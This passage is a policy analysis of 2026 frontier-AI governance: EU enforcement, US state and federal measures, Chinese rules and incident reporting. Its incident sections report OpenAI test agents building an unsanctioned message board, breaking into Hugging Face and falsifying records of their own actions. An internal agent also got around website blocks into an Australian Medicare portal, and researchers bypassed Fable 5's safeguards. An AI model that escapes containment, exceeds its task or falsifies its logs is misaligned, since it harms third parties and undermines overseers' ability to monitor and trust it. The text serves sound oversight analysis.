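The same article lets the Commission restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. OpenAI could comply with a withdrawal of Astra by cutting off European customers, because the model runs on servers OpenAI controls. A recall would have much less effect on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Any such order would apply only in the EU. A customer in Brazil could keep using a model that the Commission had judged too dangerous, and the developer could keep using it internally.

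### The first requests and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the documents were titled "Simple request for information" but were more demanding than the title suggested. Mätzler is a founder of Prighter, which represents model providers in the EU, and had found the AI Office very cooperative before August. The office now expected companies to have checked whether their models fell under the Act, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions about Article 55.

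Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions to Euractiv. Officials wanted to know how companies prevented people, or an AI, from stealing their models. They also asked how much access companies gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Many of the other questions were about copyright, including why some developers had not published a summary of their training data.

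More than 30 companies received requests, which *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) described as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission could put similar questions to dozens of companies on three continents in the same week, whereas a voluntary access agreement covers one company at a time.

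The Commission did not name the recipients, and OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among them. Virkkunen said that officials had been in close contact with some providers for months. Cornelißen cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies without such contact.

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during testing. The companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but officials judged these insufficient and had sent formal requests by October, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen confirmed in two speeches that requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models, but did not name any company. Among other topics, the requests covered whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.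 In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents.

If Euronews is right, this is the clearest example so far of what the law adds to voluntary cooperation. The AI Office could legally demand answers to its questions, with a possible fine for a misleading answer, whereas UK AISI can only ask again when it finds a company's documents inadequate.

The Commission has also mentioned its strongest powers in public. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", and urged providers to get their models under control. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had waited months for the Anthropic model. The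 access appears to have been voluntary. In late November campaigners were still urging the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market.

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are also testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). They do not need the developers' permission. If the tests revealed a serious danger, the AI Office could question the developer under the Act. British and American testers have no comparable power.

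### The dispute over models that escape during testing

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic raise a legal problem because both companies' agents broke into outside systems during tests, and Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape, and lawyers told reporters that the exemption applies to such testing.

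The Commission has some good replies based on the wording. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, which would make little sense if nothing before release mattered. The exemption also covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it offers less protection if the company had already released the model that escaped. Once a company offers a model in the EU, officials can ask how it assessed the risk of losing control of that model, including what happened during testing.

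The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this is a weaker reply because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. An accidental escape does not fit that meaning well, even if the agent breaks into a real company.

Virkkunen insisted on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That is probably right for models that a company later sells in Europe, but much more doubtful for a model that escapes from an American laboratory and is never sold in the EU, even if it attacks a European company. On the same day, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

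### Can the AI Office check what companies tell it?

In November 2026, three research and campaign groups argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the letter, which two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims independently, including their evaluation results and their use of computing power.

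The concern about relying on providers' own accounts is justified, because a provider judges which risks its model poses, chooses most of the tests and writes the Model Report. An official with only the company's documents might never learn that it had left out a failed test. Relying on the provider to report computing power is especially problematic, because the amount used in training helps determine whether the duties for systemic risk apply at all.

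Defenders of the Act can point to the outside evaluations in the code and to Article 92, which lets officials repeat a test themselves. Fines for misleading answers also discourage lying. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with providers, so an engineer who knows about the failed test could report it. Another channel is for companies that build products on a provider's model and suspect the provider of breaking the Act.

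These safeguards depend on people who can do the checking. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and its safety unit employs just over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Office is still working out basic questions about how to evaluate models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what qualifications and independence outside evaluators need. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission seeks advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. Nobody will know how well the AI Office can catch a misleading company report until it tests a frontier model under Article 92 and compares the results with what the company reported.

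### Burden and vagueness

Meta and xAI argued in 2025 that the code's requirements were excessive. Virkkunen replied that AI companies and others had helped to design it around their needs and that it gave them a clear route to compliance, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That reply is incomplete, because companies that took part in the drafting could still dislike the result, as Meta did. A better reply is that the safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, and most of the American ones were already writing frameworks, testing for dangerous capabilities and publishing safety reports. Their extra work is largely documenting these practices for officials and giving outsiders access. The objection is stronger for a smaller developer whose model only just falls into the category, because it must carry out much the same procedure with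 far fewer staff.

Other critics complain of nearly the opposite, that the code is too vague to constrain anyone. Companies must use "state-of-the-art" methods, give staff "appropriate" resources and decide for themselves which risks are acceptable. The Commission's October 2026 study of how developers assign responsibility for risk shows that the problem is real. Its legal analysis covers Commitment 8, one of ten in the safety chapter, and concentrates on the commitment's four responsibilities because they most need clarification. The study ends with a checklist for companies.

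Some vagueness in the code is useful. A rule that named particular tests in July 2025 would already be out of date, since models now solve many of the tests that were hard then. For agents, for example, the code tells companies to consider a model's autonomy and use of tools, but the European Commission, in a published answer, describes its own thinking on AI agents as preliminary. The AI Office can develop the details with companies in a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, and adjust them as the technology changes.

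That flexibility makes it harder for the Commission to prove a violation. If a developer releases a model after a three-day outside evaluation, it can argue that three days were adequate, and the Commission will have to show why they were not. A missed deadline for a Model Report is much easier to prove than a poor judgement about risk, so the first penalties may well be for late or incomplete paperwork.

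## Laws and pledges in the United States and China

The European Commission can take a model off the European market, but it cannot send inspectors into OpenAI's San Francisco offices or order Anthropic to stop using a model internally. A developer's home country could do both if its laws allowed. The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, so its oversight consists of state laws, presidential orders and pledges. China has had binding rules since 2023, but they mostly concern the content chatbots produce for the Chinese public.

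### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's law on frontier AI, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Brookings, a think tank, described it as the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

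The largest American developers easily exceed the revenue threshold. The computing threshold is less reliable, because a company that trains more efficiently can build an equally capable model without reaching it. California's Department of Technology must therefore review the definitions every year from 2027.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The victims do not have to be Californian. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law requires OpenAI to consider much smaller disasters than its own Preparedness Framework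 does.

A large developer has three main duties of disclosure under SB 53:

- **Safety framework:** The company publishes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its protection of model weights, and how it manages risks from internal deployment. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
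- **Transparency report:** The company publishes a report when it releases a new frontier model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), even frontier developers with lower revenue must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add the results of their risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part.
- **Internal deployment:** The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It does so every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

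SB 53 does not give California the power to test a model or block its release. Each developer still chooses its own thresholds and can loosen them if it explains why. But a company now breaks the law if it ignores its published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can sue it for doing so, whereas nobody could sue a company merely for breaking a Seoul commitment.

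New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December 2025. The agreed version dropped the prohibition and followed California's law closely.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
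|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main publication | Safety framework and reports on new models | Much the same |
| State bodies involved | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
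| Power to block a release | None | None |

The new office is New York's main addition. It can issue regulations and will report on the industry every year, so it could develop specialist knowledge that an emergency-services agency is unlikely to have.

These two laws give foreigners more information than almost anything else in the developers' home countries. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts California's public reports with the EU's, which go to regulators. An official in Kenya can read a company's risk assessment on the same day as an official in Sacramento. But companies can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They also send their summaries on internal deployment only to California, so foreign governments learn least about unreleased models.

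### Federal attempts to override the state laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order instead. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state laws that conflicted with the administration's lighter approach and refer them to a task force for possible court challenges, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

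The order named a Colorado law as an example of onerous regulation. It also objected to laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. That argument could threaten SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. California can reply that the reports are factual and that the leading companies published similar ones before the law required it.

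An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override state laws, but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation at the end of September 2026. The speaker of the House told reporters that technology had made an earlier House report's recommendations on AI obsolete.

### Early access for the federal government

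The administration became more interested in frontier models after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

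The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer, since this period comes before the release to partners.

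Coverage depends only on a model's hacking ability. A model that is dangerous solely because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered, although CAISI tests for that danger under its own agreements.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the order could not lawfully have authorised either, because the president had not relied on any statute that would permit it.

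Officials kept the finished framework confidential. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. A month later Conner's Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), said outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain had reason to care about the last question after UK AISI briefly lost early access that autumn.

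The order makes no commitments to other countries. The rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities it lists as possible users of AI security tools are American. Foreigners may still benefit from a clearinghouse that the order creates to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, because software companies usually send fixes for widely used programs to customers everywhere. A hospital in Nairobi would get the repair, but Kenya's government has no say in which flaws the Americans fix first.

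### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Their report reached the government.

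On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because it could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

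Export controls normally keep weapons and sensitive technology from crossing borders. American law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is how an order about foreigners could shut down a service that millions of Americans used. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

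The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. DW, the German broadcaster, reported on a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which tied the decision to security undertakings by the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four commitments to the US government:

- give designated officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
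- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but made Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests.

It is doubtful that the technique was dangerous enough to justify the order. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did little to stop anyone from using those flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested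 the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

The administration complained about Anthropic's conduct as well as its model. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official thought the company's response to the government's concerns had damaged trust. Outsiders cannot judge that complaint without a public record of what officials asked for and how Anthropic replied.

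Users in most of the world lost access to Fable 5 without explanation. UK AISI had helped to test the model's safeguards before the launch, yet the directive's wording would have covered its foreign staff like any other user. Anthropic included the new classifier when it restored the model, so any improvement reached other countries too. But the US government alone decided that there was a problem and when Anthropic had solved it.

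### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare analysis, thinks the government now runs a licensing system without calling it one, and makes the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step creates such a system but argues that the steps together do. The government sets a secret threshold, sees models early and helps choose their first users. In June it also showed that it could force a company to withdraw a model.

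Conner's best evidence is that on 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July. Nobody has shown that OpenAI complied out of fear, but ignoring such a request so soon after Anthropic's models went offline would have been reckless.

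A licensing system normally has published conditions, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order the worst version of licensing because officials acted after the release and without an agreed threshold of danger. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worried that a government that vets models could demand political concessions in return for approval, as the institute believes China's government can.

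"Licensing" overstates the government's legal power. The government has publicly forced a withdrawal only once, and export controls restrict access by foreigners. The June directive did not forbid Anthropic from training models or from letting its American staff use them, and a company that could verify nationality might have kept its American customers. Conner's description is more accurate about how companies will behave, because a developer that does not know what might trigger the next order has good reason to ask permission first.

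Conner and Anthropic both accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous release, and both want a law that sets out the procedure. Conner would add mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. Such a law could also give foreign governments a formal way to present evidence. At present, Brazil, for example, could ask the Commerce Department to restrict a model that was harming Brazilians, but the department would not have to respond.

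### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It should also ensure that models do not break into outside systems.
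2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

This structure is sensible. It covers training as well as release, and it gives directors a source of information other than the executives who want to launch a model. The dates were set later, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

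The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the four points leave much about the audits to the companies. Each company hires its own auditor. The points do not define independence, for example by excluding a firm that also sells the developer consulting services. They also do not entitle the auditor to see unreleased models, security records or messages in which staff argued about a launch. The auditor reports to the board committee, with no promise that the government or the public will see the findings.

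American financial auditing had similar problems before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and by creating a board to inspect auditors. AI auditors have no such supervisor. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might certify them, but these three companies would then have helped design the certification for their own auditors.

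A bigger uncertainty is which standard auditors will apply. The companies committed to minimum internal standards, so an auditor may confirm that a company follows its own rules without judging whether they are strict enough. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually solve this problem.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and argued that AI companies should police themselves. Duball noted that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. The libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the Accord as a path to self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), but thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained open. According to the Accord itself, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

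The government has at least assigned people to follow up on the Accord, which it did not do for the voluntary commitments of 2023. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and helps run its working group on the Accord. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. That gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws at that meeting.

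Foreign companies would benefit if the controls stopped American models from breaking into their systems. Their governments have no right to learn whether the controls work, and the administration is unlikely to grant them one. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists rejecting global governance among the themes of the American delegation's speech.

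### What Chinese law requires before release

China requires something close to official approval for many AI services, although mainly to control different dangers. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt developers that only do research or use a model internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

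China's cybersecurity standards committee explained how to do the assessment in a technical document in 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025. The 2024 version set these minimum tests:

1. The provider manually checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. It prepares at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 risks. It tries at least 1,000 of them on the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
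3. It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

The provider submits the results to the regulator's local office, and officials can test the service themselves before registering it. After launch, regulators can inspect the provider and require it to explain its training data and algorithms.

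These tests are more exact than anything in SB 53 or the EU's code of practice, but most of the 31 risks have little to do with catastrophe. They include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial law and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The 2024 document also asked providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these.

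A Chinese chatbot can pass every required test even if nobody has measured how much it would help someone attack a hospital's network. The tests also do little for users abroad, because the rules protect the public in mainland China. When a Brazilian company downloads an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, it runs the model without the filters and monitoring that Chinese law requires of services offered to the public in China. The regulator publishes lists of registered services, but not their test results.

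### Chinese companies' pledges and who checks them

Chinese companies have mostly dealt with frontier risks through voluntary promises. Seventeen signed the industry alliance's commitments in December 2024, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed at Seoul. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier safety. Unlike the Seoul text, these commitments do not require a company to set thresholds or to stop development if it cannot control a risk.

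The alliance has close ties to a research institute under China's industry ministry, so the companies have some reason to take their promises seriously. But the alliance is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a member or order it to withdraw a model. The internet regulator has power over the same companies, but the assessment it requires was not designed to check these promises.

The most detailed Chinese work on frontier risks comes from research organisations. In July 2025 the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, published a framework for managing these risks. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. The laboratory also tested a range of Chinese and American models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It found that none had crossed a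 red line, though most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion.

Foreign governments can read those results but not the regulator's files. However, the results are from 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. No Chinese developer has to use the framework or give the laboratory a model before release.

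## How serious incidents are reported, and what happened in 2026

Governments learn most of what they know about frontier models around the time of release, when companies publish risk assessments or, in China, register a service. They also need to know when a model causes harm later, or breaks out of a test before its release. The EU and California already require developers to report some incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems several times, and the people affected mostly found out in ways other than these mandatory reports.

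### Who must report, to whom and how fast

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Voluntary notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories that have a model with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, from 2027 | Any company that chooses to |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anyone the company chooses |
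| Deadline for first report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | None |
| Governments elsewhere | No duty to tell those outside the EU | No general duty to tell them | No general duty to tell them | The company decides |

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report it "without undue delay", and the code of practice turns that phrase into deadlines:

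- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules.

The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report can be incomplete. The company then updates it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, must still report without undue delay, but the code's deadlines do not bind it.

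California's law uses the term "critical safety incident" and lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

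This list is much narrower than the European one. If a thief copied the weights of OpenAI's best model and nobody had yet been harmed, OpenAI would have five days to tell the AI Office but would probably not have to report the theft to California as an incident. The reports California receives are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services can share them with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymized summary each year. New York's law follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline.

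All other reporting is voluntary. Members of the Frontier Model Forum warn one another about threats and flaws, but the Forum told a government workshop in May 2026 that it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting. A company can also write to the victim, brief a government institute or publish a blog post. OpenAI and Anthropic did all three in 2026.

### July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

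A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) described it as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve data as proof.

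- 7–8 July: OpenAI starts the test on tens of thousands of agents. Some of the tasks are impossible by mistake, and agents with those tasks look for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July one of them sets up a message board, although OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.
- 11 July: Agents begin to attack Hugging Face. By the afternoon roughly 700 of them are taking part.
- 12 July: Many of the agents' runs end, and the attack winds down.
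- 21 July: OpenAI publicly reports the break-in, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore.
- 29 July: Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, start work at OpenAI's offices. They spend six days there over three visits, the last ending on 16 August.
- 26 August: METR publishes its findings. OpenAI releases its own technical report the same week.
- By October: The European Commission sends formal requests for information, and in November it asks further questions.
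- 16 November: California sues OpenAI.

OpenAI was slow to notice the attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* put the delay at about a week and reported that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI found out well after Hugging Face was out of danger and the FBI knew about the intrusion. If those people are right, ordinary defences against hackers caught the agents before OpenAI did.

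METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, because they believed an automated judge would disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built that check into the test. Early press coverage had instead described a theft that would help the models cheat. Many agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks.

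The agents also studied how to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries, all of them small. This matters for every reporting scheme because a developer's account of an incident depends heavily on such records. An agent that learned to falsify them on a larger scale could lead an honest company to file an inaccurate report.

### What METR could and could not examine

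OpenAI gave METR unusually good access. The researchers had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI staff answered their questions. When the researchers noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Three people could not read so many very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents using those models, though METR described the agents as often unreliable.

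OpenAI also chose the dates that METR would examine and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR wrote that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The researchers acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They said this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

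The larger gap is in the investigation's scope, which left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. METR's report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, but much weaker evidence about how well OpenAI supervised them, which an overseer would also want to know. American air-crash investigators can demand records from an unwilling airline, whereas METR worked by invitation and on the questions OpenAI had agreed to.

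METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Narrower investigations could come first and give the public basic facts quickly. No current law gives private investigators such as METR a right to this access.

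### The official response to the break-in

On 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. Officials also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

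The first two of those questions show that, four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still trying to establish the number of incidents and their effects in Europe. It isn't publicly clear whether either company had filed a serious-incident report under the code. Any reports they had filed evidently did not give officials complete information.

California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation concerns prevention more than late reporting. A court could eventually order changes or penalties, but by early December the case was less than three weeks old.

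OpenAI made its main changes, pausing training in August and adding new security requirements for internal work, before any authority compelled it to. But researchers told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### June: the Medicare portal in Australia

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its old records and found an earlier break-in. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 24 September that it began when OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine (*Press conference*, 2026). Websites repeatedly blocked the model, he said, and it found a way around the blocks into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

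Most of the dates below come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) put in chronological order. These dates are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June, although Albanese and OpenAI date it to 18 June.

- 19 June: The agent fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then breaks into the Medicare portal, which the agency Services Australia runs, and reads both public and non-public files.
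- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after a review of "billions" of test and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: Services Australia confirms that the flaw exists and reports it to the government's cybersecurity centre.
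- 19 September: The prime minister's office, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator have now all heard about it, nine days after OpenAI's email.
- 22 September: Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time.
- 24 September: Albanese speaks to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and tells the public.

The direct harm seems to have been small. The portal held statistics and no patient records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in. But the agent did write a small test file to a government server. The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the safeguards that the company's public models normally have. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which collects press reports on the case, the model reached four Australian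 government systems in all.

OpenAI said it waited a month after its discovery to send the email because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. It has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its explanation is hard to reconcile with the email, which was five paragraphs long and went to a general inbox. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, had met Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the matter.

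### What Australia did about it

OpenAI is not based in Australia, and no Australian law required it to report the breach as an AI incident. But it had a market there, and the public was very angry. On 28 September, the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) and promised to work with the government on how developers should disclose such cases. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology in person at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman did not attend.

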